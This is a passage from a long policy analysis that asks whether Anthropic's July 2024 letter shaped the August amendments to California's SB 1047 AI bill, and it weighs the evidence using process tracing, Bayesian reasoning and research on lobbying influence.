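Anthropic reached a similar verdict. In his letter to Newsom of 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote that the bill appeared to be "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). He listed customer checks, the deadline for reporting incidents and overly broad whistleblower protections among the issues lawmakers had not addressed. All three issues remained in the final text, although lawmakers made one concession on contractors. His list omitted the definition of critical harm, where Anthropic also failed to get what it wanted.

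The agreement between 53% and "halfway" is reassuring but not very strong evidence. Amodei wrote before the floor amendments and did not explain how he weighed the provisions. He also had a reason to stress what Anthropic had won, because he was explaining why a bill the company had refused to support now probably did more good than harm. A company still hoping for changes would have had a reason to play down what it had won.

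### Changes outside the letter

A score based on an actor's requests leaves out any changes the actor did not mention. The August amendments included several such changes, and some made the bill more demanding.

The most important amendment required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules for auditors, whereas under the earlier version the Frontier Model Division would only have issued guidance. The amendments also let the Attorney General seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings, and required developers to publish redacted audit reports. Anthropic had not discussed audits in its July letter, though it had argued against new rulemaking in general.

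In August, Amodei worried that ambiguity in the auditors' role could bring back some of the pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic had wanted to remove. Developers would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations, but the auditor would check their compliance with every requirement, including the duty to take reasonable care. Amodei also named third-party auditors as one way to make regulation adaptable, so Anthropic was not opposed to audits as such. Subtracting a point for the binding rules lowers the company's score from 53% to 47%.

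The amendments also enlarged the Board of Frontier Models from five members to nine and added seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and AI safety. Another amendment allowed the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner to publish whistleblowers' complaints with sensitive information removed.

Some changes to liability were also absent from the letter, and not all of them favoured developers. The bill now applied only to harms that a developer's model had caused or "materially enabled", which protected a developer if an attacker would have managed just as well without the model. But the amendments also narrowed an exception for harms based on public information, which now had to be reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. It was no longer enough that a virologist could have pieced the information together from obscure papers.

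These changes show that lawmakers did more than choose between the July text and Anthropic's version. Anyone who says Anthropic wrote the amendments has to explain why they included binding rules that its chief executive then complained about.

### Who else wanted the same changes

When the bill passed, the headline of Crouse (2024), *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, named only Anthropic as a source of the amendments. Wiener described them more broadly, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). He said they addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" and the needs of the open-source community, though they did not include everything that everyone had requested.

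Several of Anthropic's successes concerned provisions that other groups had already attacked. By June, the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, had complained about "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability". A month later, Anthropic asked to remove the perjury provision, and only as a minor change. The Chamber's complaint also covered, at least in part, penalties imposed before any harm occurred, and Wiener had by then agreed to restructure enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

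The pricing rules required developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices. In a hearing transcript from CalMatters, Wiener defends price transparency as a way to give start-ups a chance to buy computing power. But Calvin attributes the removal of these rules to feedback from start-ups as well as larger companies, so some of the businesses Wiener wanted to help had apparently objected to them.

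Anthropic wrote in its letter that "many stakeholders" worried about how much freedom the Frontier Model Division would have and how it might affect start-ups and independent developers, which suggests that Anthropic was not alone in opposing the new office. Calvin likewise refers to stakeholders who feared excessive institutional overhead, without naming any. An organisation could have wanted the Division gone because it objected to the office's cost, its power or the whole bill, and removing the Division would have answered each objection to some degree.

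Requests about fine-tuning came from people with different concerns. Open-source developers feared acquiring legal duties by modifying someone else's model. Calvin presents the $10 million threshold, and the clarification that only a developer's own fine-tuning would count towards it, as protection for them. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had doubted that a model's original developer could guarantee its safety after somebody else retrained it with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. They cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on just 50 to 100 examples.

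The committee responded by letting the Division revise the computing threshold from 2027. Anthropic, open-source developers and committee staff had all identified the fine-tuning rule as a problem, but they did not all want the same solution, so counting their comments as one request would exaggerate how much they agreed.

A shared phrase can be equally misleading. The Chamber of Commerce and Anthropic both complained that the bill put developers in a "catch-22" over testing. The Chamber was referring to the exemption that required a certificate before training. The privacy committee had abolished that exemption in June. Anthropic meant that developers might have to test a model before letting outsiders test it. The June amendment did not address Anthropic's concern, so the Chamber's letter cannot be the reason for the evaluation exception in the final text.

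The House Democrats are unlikely to have requested the August changes. Eight of them wrote to Newsom on 15 August, the day the committee amended the bill. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight, told the Assembly's Speaker that the amendments had greatly improved the bill but that it should still fail. They argued that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support such a law, that the bill would discourage open-source development, and that Congress should take the lead. On the earlier scale, the bill had moved towards their position but was still far from it.

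They also supported the whistleblower protections, which Anthropic wanted to narrow. Wiener had promised the privacy committee in June that he would expand these protections, so Anthropic was arguing against a legislator's existing commitment. The main whistleblower provision remained broad. Anthropic's letter might still have prevented a further expansion, but measuring preference attainment would miss that effect and count the letter as a failure.

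Comparing Anthropic with its largest rivals is harder because the June analysis quotes the trade associations but does not list individual requests from OpenAI, Google or Meta, and Calvin refers to "larger companies" without naming them. Any of these developers could have made some of Anthropic's requests in private or through an association. The evidence shows that many groups disliked certain provisions, but it does not include a complete list of each group's requests.

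### Requests that appear only in Anthropic's letter

When many groups request the same change, its adoption is weak evidence that any one of them influenced lawmakers. If several trade associations, start-ups and developers all wanted the pricing rules removed, lawmakers might well have removed them even if Anthropic had asked for nothing. The match between Anthropic's letter and the outcome would be stronger evidence of its influence if only Anthropic had requested the change and lawmakers were unlikely to think of it themselves.

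Comparing Anthropic's letter with the July bill, the arguments in the June analysis and Calvin's account of other people's concerns suggests a few changes that may be due to Anthropic's advocacy. None of these sources attributes to another group a request for the evaluation exception, for less reproducible test descriptions before training, for replacing filings to the Division with a redacted public protocol, or for removing contractors from the whistleblower rules. Anthropic got only part of what it wanted on the last of these.

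Even these requests vary in how strongly they suggest the developer's influence. Once lawmakers had decided to abolish the Division, developers needed somewhere else to send their protocols. Publishing them and giving a copy to the Attorney General was a fairly natural solution, and Wiener's staff could have arrived at it without help. Developers refine their tests as they go, which Calvin gives as a practical reason for moving the test details to a later stage. Another company that had tested models could have raised the same point.

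A matching number is stronger evidence of copying than a matching general idea, such as lighter penalties, when the number could easily have been different. Anthropic asked for a $10 million fine-tuning threshold and for developers to keep their protocols for five years. Neither figure appears in the corresponding provisions of the July bill. The final text contained both, although it started the five years only after a model had gone out of use and left out the 10% part of the fine-tuning formula.

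These matches are not very distinctive, however. Five years is a common period for keeping records, and $10 million is a round figure and a tenth of the bill's existing $100 million floor. Someone drafting a threshold for open-source developers could have chosen it for that reason alone. Anthropic's letter was also long, detailed and public, so it was more likely than a two-paragraph objection to contain the only known request for a particular change. If another developer had proposed the same $10 million in a private email on 10 July, that match would lose most of its significance.

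## Testing whether a request caused a change

Anthropic got about half of what it asked for on SB 1047, but that doesn't show whether lawmakers made the changes because of its letter. Researchers usually test this with process tracing, which checks each step between a request and a change. According to Dür, researchers studying whether a lobby caused a change examine what the group wanted, how it tried to get it, whether it had access to decision-makers and how they responded. Researchers also check how closely the outcome matched the group's wishes and whether the group said it was satisfied.

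Dür's main example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders. Cowles argued that the Round Table helped bring about the Single European Act, the treaty that committed European governments to a single market. Her evidence was that the group had access to key decision-makers, that its ideas reappeared in their decisions, and that its campaign coincided with the renewed push for integration. One would expect all of this if the Round Table was influential, but some of it could also be true if governments had wanted a single market anyway. A researcher therefore needs a way to judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports the claim of influence.

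### Four tests

Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests of a hypothesis in his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), and David Collier developed them in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011). The tests differ in whether the evidence must exist if the hypothesis is true, and whether it could exist if the hypothesis is false. For example, the hypothesis might be that lawmakers would not have made a particular amendment to SB 1047 without Anthropic's letter.

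A **straw in the wind** is evidence that makes the hypothesis slightly more or less likely. About a week before the August amendments, a Meta policy manager called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). This suggests that Meta had not sent Wiener its own list of edits, which makes it a little more likely that Anthropic's list mattered. But Meta could still have proposed changes privately.

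A **hoop test** checks for something that must be true if the hypothesis is true, so failing it rules the hypothesis out. For example, a request must come before the decision it supposedly caused. The August amendments moved CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, to the University of California. The California Assembly analysis records that by June, Wiener had promised to work on placing it within the state's university system. A lobby that first asked for this in July could hardly have been the source of the idea. Anthropic's letter of 23 July passes the timing test for the amendments of 15 August, but so does a letter opposing the bill that NVCA (2024), the national association of venture capital investors, sent to the same committee chair on 6 August.

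A **smoking gun** is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist if the hypothesis were false. An email from Wiener's staff telling the bill's drafters to make a change only because Anthropic had asked for it would come close. Failing to find such an email would mean little, because staff can give these instructions by phone. An email that only forwarded Anthropic's wording would be weaker evidence, since the staff might have made a similar change for someone else.

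A **doubly decisive** test can both confirm a hypothesis and rule it out, but the evidence for one is rare. Suppose Wiener's staff had kept a complete log of who requested each amendment and whether they would have made it anyway. An entry showing that they acted only because of Anthropic would all but prove the hypothesis, and one showing another reason would all but refute it.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

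Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. They use Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how likely the hypothesis seemed before the new evidence, and the posterior odds express how likely it seems afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

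Suppose someone starts with a 0.30 probability that Anthropic's letter was necessary for an amendment. The prior odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. They then find evidence that is three times as likely if the letter was necessary than if it was not. The posterior odds are 0.43 × 3, or about 1.29, which is a probability of 1.29 ÷ 2.29, or about 0.56.

The conclusion depends heavily on the prior probability. The same evidence would raise a prior of 0.10 to only 0.25, but a prior of 0.50 to 0.75. When two people state their priors, readers can at least see whether they disagree about the evidence or about what they believed beforehand.

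The next table expresses the four tests in the same way, with illustrative probabilities and a prior of 0.30.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the letter was necessary | Chance if it was not | Probability after finding the evidence | Probability after finding it absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
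| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Missing records can lead process tracing to underestimate influence. A missing record should count heavily against influence only when influence would almost certainly have produced it. In the table's smoking-gun row, failing to find an incriminating email lowers the probability of influence only from 0.30 to 0.26, because most influence would not have produced such an email.

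### The end of the Frontier Model Division

Many critics of SB 1047 disliked the Frontier Model Division. Would it have survived if Anthropic had never written?

The earlier drafts give no sign that lawmakers planned to abolish the Division. Staff at the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described a state oversight body in the version they analysed for the April hearing. The June version gave the Division the power to accredit auditors and charge fees, and Wiener agreed to keep working on the structure and duties of the board that would supervise it. He therefore probably decided after mid-June to abolish the Division. That timing fits Anthropic having changed his mind, but another company's objection or the bill's cost could also have done so.

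The cost explanation is plausible. Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test* pointed out that removing the Division would probably make the bill cheaper, a key consideration when California was short of money. Lawmakers made the change in the Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills cost. But the June version let the Division charge fees to cover its administrative costs, so the long-term saving to the state may have been small.

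The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File* (2024) lists the result for SB 1047 as "Do pass as amended" and gives no reason, so it doesn't show whether a request caused the amendments. On the same day, the committee held a bill on an AI research hub, which might suggest reluctance to pay for new AI institutions. But it also passed a bill on a California American Freedmen Affairs Agency without amendments, so it was not refusing every new public body.

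Comparing the wording is little help either, since a deletion leaves no text behind. Anthropic did ask lawmakers to give the Government Operations Agency power over the threshold for covered models, and they did. But the Division would have been part of this agency, so the agency was the obvious body to take over its work.

Overall, the evidence is only slightly more likely if Anthropic's letter was necessary for the Division's removal than if it was not. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise a prior probability of 0.30 to 0.34. Because so many others objected to the Division, a prior of 0.15 may be more reasonable, and the same evidence would raise that to only 0.17. Anthropic probably added to the pressure on Wiener, but it is hard to argue that the Division would have survived without its letter.

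### The quality of a developer's protocol

A better candidate for Anthropic's influence is the rule that courts should consider the quality of a developer's protocol when deciding whether it took reasonable care. In July, Anthropic proposed a clause saying that the protocol's quality "should be a factor" after a catastrophe. Calvin, describing the August amendments for one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that "factors like the quality of a developer's safety and security protocol" were now relevant.

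The request was also more distinctive than a complaint about a new office. It came from Anthropic's plan to rely on deterrence, and companies that only wanted less liability had no obvious reason to make the same request.

However, lawmakers might have arrived at this rule without Anthropic. The June bill already required the Division to draft jury instructions that compared a developer's protocol with those of its peers. Once lawmakers abolished the Division, they needed another place for that comparison, and a list of factors in the bill was a natural one. Wiener had also promised in June to refine the bill's terminology. "Reasonable care", as Calvin notes, is the most common standard in existing liability law, so a lawyer looking to replace "reasonable assurance" would probably have thought of it.

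The amendments also went further than Anthropic had asked, making reasonable care the standard throughout the bill. Anthropic had wanted courts to consider the protocol's quality once a catastrophe had occurred. This difference makes it less likely that Wiener's staff simply copied the proposal, though they could have started from it and applied it more widely.

A match this close might be three times likelier if Anthropic's letter was necessary than if the drafters had reworked the jury instructions on their own. A prior of 0.30 would then become 0.56. The June draft is a good reason to start lower, since it shows that lawmakers were already thinking along these lines. From a prior of 0.20, the same match leads to 0.43. (Reducing the likelihood ratio as well because of the June draft would count that evidence twice.)

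Anthropic therefore has a stronger claim to have caused this change than to have caused the end of the Division, but the odds that its letter was necessary are still about even. These figures are for the rule as a whole, and Anthropic could more easily have caused a smaller change, such as the prominence the final text gave to protocol quality.

### What the people involved said

Researchers can also ask people which groups were influential, usually through surveys in which groups rate their own influence or that of their peers, or outside observers rate the groups. Political scientists call the result attributed influence. The method is fairly cheap, and the answers can reflect phone calls and private meetings that never appear in documents. But as Dür points out, it measures perceptions of influence, and it rarely shows which provision a group changed.

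Each kind of witness has its own biases. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents don't organise against it. Peers may lack information, or exaggerate a rival's influence to provoke a backlash. In research on European trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had much more influence than they did, while business lobbyists complained about the power of campaign groups. Expert observers may rely too much on a few famous cases or on the common belief that large companies are powerful.

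Wiener is the most important witness on SB 1047 because he decided which amendments to accept. Pluribus News quotes him as saying of Anthropic that "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments they proposed", and that he believed the changes addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* gives a shorter version of the statement and says he made it to TechCrunch, a technology news site. Slashdot's *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote* relays TechCrunch's report, which credited "Anthropic and other opponents" with suggesting amendments.

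Pluribus News and Silicon Republic printed versions of Wiener's statement that differ by one word. In the Pluribus News version, Wiener clearly credits Anthropic with proposing some of the amendments. Silicon Republic leaves out "they", so in its version the amendments could have come from anyone. Wiener doesn't say which amendments Anthropic proposed, or whether he would have made them anyway.

Wiener also had reasons to credit Anthropic. He called it "a world leader on both innovation and safety", and its approval could reassure Assembly members who worried about harming the industry. The company had not yet decided whether to support the amended bill, so praising its suggestions might have helped win its support. Mentioning "many others in the industry" let him present the bill as a broader compromise. His statement is good evidence that he took Anthropic's letter seriously, but much weaker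 evidence that any particular change depended on it.

The bill's sponsors credited a wider group for the amendments. Dan Hendrycks, who led the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told Pluribus News that the amendments reflected "months of constructive dialogue" with industry, start-ups and academics. Calvin's summary for the same group credited various stakeholders without naming Anthropic. Start-ups and academics were prominent among the bill's critics, so the sponsors benefited from showing that they had listened. If Hendrycks was right about the timing, some changes may have been under discussion before Anthropic sent its letter, although Anthropic could have taken part in those discussions.

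In August, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that lawmakers had adopted many of "our amendments". He was claiming that Anthropic had proposed the changes, but not that it had caused them. He also wrote that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its backers had underestimated the need to avoid unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". This suggests that pressure from critics mattered, but not which critics made the difference. Amodei had reason to stress Anthropic's influence, but claiming too much would have strengthened the complaint that AI companies write their own rules.

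Opponents had reasons to play down the concessions or to present them as favours to large companies. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* claimed that Wiener had strategically saved overdue changes for August to reset the debate after widespread opposition. It also claimed that he had abolished the Division "in name only" by renaming it the Board of Frontier Models. That isn't quite right. Some of the Division's powers survived, but the June version already had both a Division and a Board to supervise it.

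Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance" and appeased "a couple of leading AI companies". His remark supports the idea that large developers mattered, but he was arguing that lawmakers had ignored universities and open-source developers. The two members of Congress who wrote to the Assembly's Speaker that August credited Wiener and the Assembly with the improvements (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). But they were asking the Speaker to stop the bill, so they had good reason to be polite to his colleagues.

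Some critics who wanted a stronger law blamed Anthropic. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quotes one of them, de Castro e Silva, saying companies like Anthropic "played a significant role in watering down these regulations". She objected that the amended bill would act mainly after harm had occurred. Her description of the change is broadly fair, but she doesn't provide evidence that Anthropic caused it. Criticism is also more effective when it names a powerful company than when it blames a diffuse coalition.

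News reports are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog credited Anthropic with several of the changes, but it cited TechCrunch. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) said the company "helped to influence" the revisions, the same phrase THE Journal used. Silicon Republic credited Anthropic with the limit on lawsuits before a catastrophe, although the California Chamber of Commerce had objected to such penalties earlier.

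Treating repeated reports as independent evidence can produce a large error. If four independent witnesses each provided evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 81, which would raise a probability of 0.30 to 0.97. If all four were repeating one statement by Wiener, the combined ratio would be only 3, and the probability would rise to 0.56.

### When measures of influence disagree

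Surveys can show whether attributed influence agrees with other measures of influence for the same groups. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, surveyed 312 organisations and other stakeholders in Swiss energy policy. They compared how influential each stakeholder thought it was, how influential others thought it was, and how far policy matched its preferences. For the last measure, they also used documents from several government consultations.

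The two measures based on perception, self-rated influence and reputation for influence, showed signs of a common pattern, but preference attainment was distributed quite differently. Stakeholders with larger political budgets rated themselves as more influential and had stronger reputations for influence, but they were less likely to get what they wanted. All three relationships were statistically significant.

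Oeri and colleagues note that measuring influence by reputation may give too much weight to visible activities such as advertising campaigns, which richer groups can more easily afford. But rich groups might also fight harder battles or do more counteractive lobbying, in which case preference attainment would make them look less influential than they are. The study can't show which measure is closest to the truth, because none of them measures what would have happened without the lobbying.

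Choosing a different measure can therefore reverse a conclusion about who has influence, even when the groups are the same. This is a reason to be careful with claims about Anthropic, which is well known and publishes its positions in detail. Journalists could compare Anthropic's letter with the SB 1047 amendments, so its reputation for influence over the bill may rest partly on the same match that gave it a score of about half on its requests. The reputation and the score may therefore not be independent evidence of influence.

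### Records that could settle the question

The most useful records would be the drafts that Wiener's staff wrote between the version of 3 July and the amendments of 15 August. If dated, the drafts could show when the staff removed the Division and when they first included protocol quality as a factor. Emails and notes attached to them might show why. If the staff had compared Anthropic's letter with the bill line by line, their comments could show which changes they had already planned and which were new to them.

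Requests from other lobbies matter just as much. Anthropic's claim would be much weaker if another company asked for the protocol-quality factor in early July, and stronger if a full set of letters and emails showed that nobody else did. Cost estimates for the Division from the Appropriations Committee or the state's Department of Finance would help test whether lawmakers abolished it to save money.

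Some of these records are hard to obtain. California's main public-records law doesn't cover the Legislature, which has its own Legislative Open Records Act. That act lets legislators withhold preliminary drafts and their correspondence, but the public can generally inspect a committee's official file on a bill. Researchers can also request records from state agencies that commented on the bill. The companies and sponsors could publish their own emails.

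Interviews could fill some of the gaps, since a researcher can ask follow-up questions about what the documents leave out. Dür warns that people misremember events and later fit them into a neat story, and that researchers tend to interview whoever is easiest to reach. Questioning Wiener's staff, committee staff and lobbyists separately would help, as would asking them why each change was made before the interviewer mentions Anthropic. The researcher would still need to check their answers against dated documents. A draft from before 23 July that already omitted the Division would show that Anthropic's letter was not needed for that change, though Anthropic might have made the same request earlier by phone.

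## Whether one company's support changes the odds of passage

Dated drafts could show why lawmakers changed a provision of SB 1047, but they would help much less in determining whether a company's support made the bill more likely to pass. A bill passes or fails only once, and legislators seldom explain their votes. Political scientists have therefore looked for the effect of support across many bills, and a few have run experiments on legislators.

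### Averages across many issues

The broadest attempt is the project Dür cited, which covered 98 policy issues. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues wanted a random sample of the issues lobbyists work on, because earlier research had concentrated on famous cases and bills that reached a vote. They picked organisations from federal disclosure reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each for the last issue they had worked on. The answers ranged from trade with China to Medicaid's payments for clinical social workers. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. They found 2,221 major advocates, or about 23 per issue, and about 40% of these advocates were government officials.

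Policy changed little on most of the issues the book studied. According to its description on Chicago Reference, 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One of the best predictors of success was whether a side was defending existing policy. A company that supports a new regulation therefore starts at a disadvantage.

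*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign by nearly 100 groups, from telephone companies to consumer organisations, to persuade Congress to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nobody organised against them. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and postponed it. Supporters then tried to attach it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next session the budget surplus had gone, and the proposal had lost its chance of passing. Another endorsement would hardly have helped, since the campaign had not failed for lack of support.

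These results mostly concern money, but a company can matter for reasons other than its budget. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the positions of a small, entrenched group of top lobbies affect which policies the government adopts, even though total spending on each side cancels out. If so, one supporter could matter much more than another. But this offers little support for the idea that Anthropic had a large effect in 2024, because the company had not yet reported any lobbying expenses in California.

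In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015), the economist Karam Kang estimated the effect of lobbying in percentage points. She traced 538 energy policies through 445 bills in the Congress of 2007–2008. She followed policies rather than bills because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another. A tax credit for solar power, for example, failed with an energy bill and then became law as part of the bailout of the financial industry. Only 45 of the policies (8.4%) became law, and 387 never reached the floor of either house.

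Because disclosure reports don't break spending down by policy, Kang built a model in which competing coalitions each spend money on a policy until a further dollar would bring them less than a dollar in expected benefit. She estimated that this spending changed a policy's chance of enactment by an average of 0.05 percentage points. A coalition facing no competition would have had to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance by 1.2 points. When several coalitions lobbied, their efforts partly cancelled out.

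Kang estimated that an average policy was worth over $500 million to a coalition, so even a 1.2-point change in its probability of passage would be worth about $6 million. Coalitions may therefore spend heavily on lobbying even if it rarely decides whether a policy passes.

Kang's estimate covers only the effect of lobbying spending on whether a policy passes once it has been introduced. *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (Kang, 2015), a summary of the research, cautions that lobbies may also influence which policies Congress considers, and leaves their effect on the content of bills to future research. The model also can't represent a company that breaks with its industry, because Kang assumed that the major companies in each part of the energy sector lobbied together.

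### Support and opposition in state legislatures

Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, unlike the federal government, require lobbies to report their positions on bills. Butler and Miller (2022) used these reports in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* to compare support with opposition. They found that lobbying predicted what happened to bills, and that opposition was a stronger predictor than support. Lobbying didn't appear to win committee members' votes, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, report that Butler and Miller's data covered more than 26,000 bills, and that a bill was less likely to clear committee when at least half of the lobbyists working on it were opposed, even if it had supporters.

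Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* likewise reports that lobbying on the climate bill Congress considered in 2009 was significantly more effective when it came from firms that expected to lose money under the bill. If opposition generally has more effect than support, a company's decision not to fight a bill may matter more than its endorsement. This is only a limited argument for Anthropic's importance to SB 1047, because the bill already had many opponents and one more might have made little difference.

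Cohen and colleagues studied 1,914 California Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020 on subjects affected by climate change, such as water, energy and farming. They counted letters of support using the lists of supporters in committee analyses. About 60% of the bills cleared committee. Each additional letter of support from a major lobby was associated with 1.2 times the odds of clearing committee.

A bill with a 60% chance of passing has odds of 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). Multiplying these by 1.2 gives 1.8, or a chance of about 64%. The letter would therefore raise a typical bill's chance by about four percentage points. It would add less to a bill that was already likely to pass, raising a 90% chance to 91.5%. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the relationship was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted a lobby as major if it had also lobbied on the bill in question, instead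 of judging by its activity in the previous session.

The variety of a bill's supporters seemed to matter more. Cohen and colleagues sorted the letter writers by policy area and type of organisation, and gave each bill a score that rose with the number of support letters and the variety of groups that sent them. With other factors held at their average, a bill with no letters of support had a 52% chance of clearing committee, and a bill near the top of the range of scores had an 84% chance.

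Suppose ten similar advocacy groups support a bill that has a 60% chance of clearing committee. Based on the researchers' score and their estimate of its effect, a letter from an eleventh advocacy group would be associated with an increase of about half a percentage point in that chance. For a letter from a technology company with little history of lobbying, the increase would be about two points, because the company would add a new kind of supporter. SB 1047 already had the support of some small AI firms and investors, so Anthropic would have added less variety than the company in this example.

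### Why supporters may be following the bill

These figures from state legislatures are correlations, and lobbies don't choose bills at random. A company may prefer to endorse a bill that looks likely to pass, because it gains a reputation for being constructive and avoids being associated with a failure. This creates selection bias, because the bills that attract support differ from other bills before anyone supports them.

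To see how large the bias can be, imagine 100 strong bills that each have an 80% chance of passing and 100 weak ones that each have a 20% chance. A company endorses 60 of the strong bills and 10 of the weak ones, and its endorsements have no effect. On average, 50 of its 70 endorsed bills pass (71%), compared with 50 of the other 130 (38%). This 33-point gap exists only because the company mostly endorsed bills that were already likely to pass, but it could be mistaken for the effect of the endorsements.

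Selection can also hide a real effect. If a company speaks up only when a bill is in trouble, its endorsed bills may fail more often than others even though each endorsement helped. Opponents are selective too, because they have little reason to fight a bill that is unlikely to pass. In Cohen and colleagues' data, bills that lobbyists ignored cleared committee more than 80% of the time, while those with 50 or more recorded instances of lobbying had almost no chance. Lobbying may have killed some of those bills, but ambitious bills also attract more lobbyists and would probably be harder to pass even without lobbying.

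Researchers can adjust for observable differences, such as the party of a bill's author or the number of committees that must approve the bill, but not easily for a private promise by the Speaker to bring a bill to the floor. A company that hears about the promise and then endorses the bill will look influential in the data.

Anthropic's record fits the pattern of endorsing bills that were already advancing. It assessed SB 1047 favourably after the bill had cleared the Senate and the Assembly's committees, and it endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final votes. Counting these as one success and one failure, or as two successes in the Legislature, would show very little about what the company contributed.

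### Experiments on legislators

If a lobbyist chooses at random which legislators to contact, those contacted and those not contacted should differ only by chance, so any consistent difference in their later behaviour is probably due to the contact.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four such experiments, run in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who knew many legislators briefed a random selection of them in person on bills to help veterans. A legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information. In a northern state, a college's lobbyist sent legislators information about education funding, and the president of a trade association for colleges later did the same. The researchers counted how many legislators then cosponsored the veterans' bills or posted support for the education programmes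 on Twitter.

| Experiment | Who provided the information | Support without the information | Support with the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | Citizen advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | Legislative staffer | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Education funding, 2016 | College lobbyist | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Education funding, 2017 | College lobbyist | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Student aid, 2018 | Trade association president | 0.0% | 0.0% |

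The lobbyists had no detectable effect in any of the experiments. The first three could have missed a positive effect of up to about three points, but probably not a much larger one. Camp and colleagues concluded that information can persuade legislators but that they are cautious about accepting it from lobbyists. The evidence that information persuades legislators is weaker than the table suggests. By chance, the staffer had received more of the popular bills. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the staffer's effect at only 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

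An experiment in California had a very different result. *Social Lobbying* (2022), by Christian Grose and three colleagues, one of them a partner at a lobbying firm, describes how a lobbying firm randomly divided the state's legislators into three groups. It asked one group to meet in their offices and another to meet in a restaurant, and left the third alone. At each meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a policy publicly on social media. According to the researchers' own summary in Good Authority, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, legislators lobbied socially supported the policy over 25 points more often than those in either of the other groups.

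Camp and colleagues cite a 12-point increase from the same experiment. The gap may exist because the higher figure covers legislators the lobbyist actually met, while the lower one covers everyone assigned to a meeting, but the summary doesn't make this clear. Both figures are large compared with the results in the table. The experiment also suggests that a conventional office meeting achieved little, and that social lobbying worked least well on legislators ideologically distant from the interest group.

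Neither set of experiments measured votes. A legislator risks almost nothing by posting a message about student aid, whereas voting for SB 1047 meant defying the state's largest industry. Camp and colleagues also intervened late, when the content of most of the bills was largely settled, and they suggest that lobbying could matter more when legislators are drafting a bill or a committee is amending it. Their results are therefore more relevant to a late endorsement, such as Anthropic's of SB 53, than to its July 2024 letter proposing amendments to SB 1047.

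### A regulated company that breaks with its industry

The lobbyists in these experiments asked for things that obviously benefited the people they represented. Legislators could already guess that a college lobbyist would say colleges need more money. They would be less likely to expect a company to support a law restricting its own business, but there are too few such cases to learn much about them from the averages. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the power of any individual group, and that one company, such as the utility Pacific Gas & Electric, might make a big difference.

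The argument that such a company deserves special attention relies on the idea of a costly signal, a statement that is more believable because making it would hurt someone who knew it was false. Many legislators considering SB 1047 wanted to know whether developers could comply without serious harm to their business. A developer that thought the bill unworkable would have had a strong reason not to endorse it, since it would have had to comply if the bill became law.

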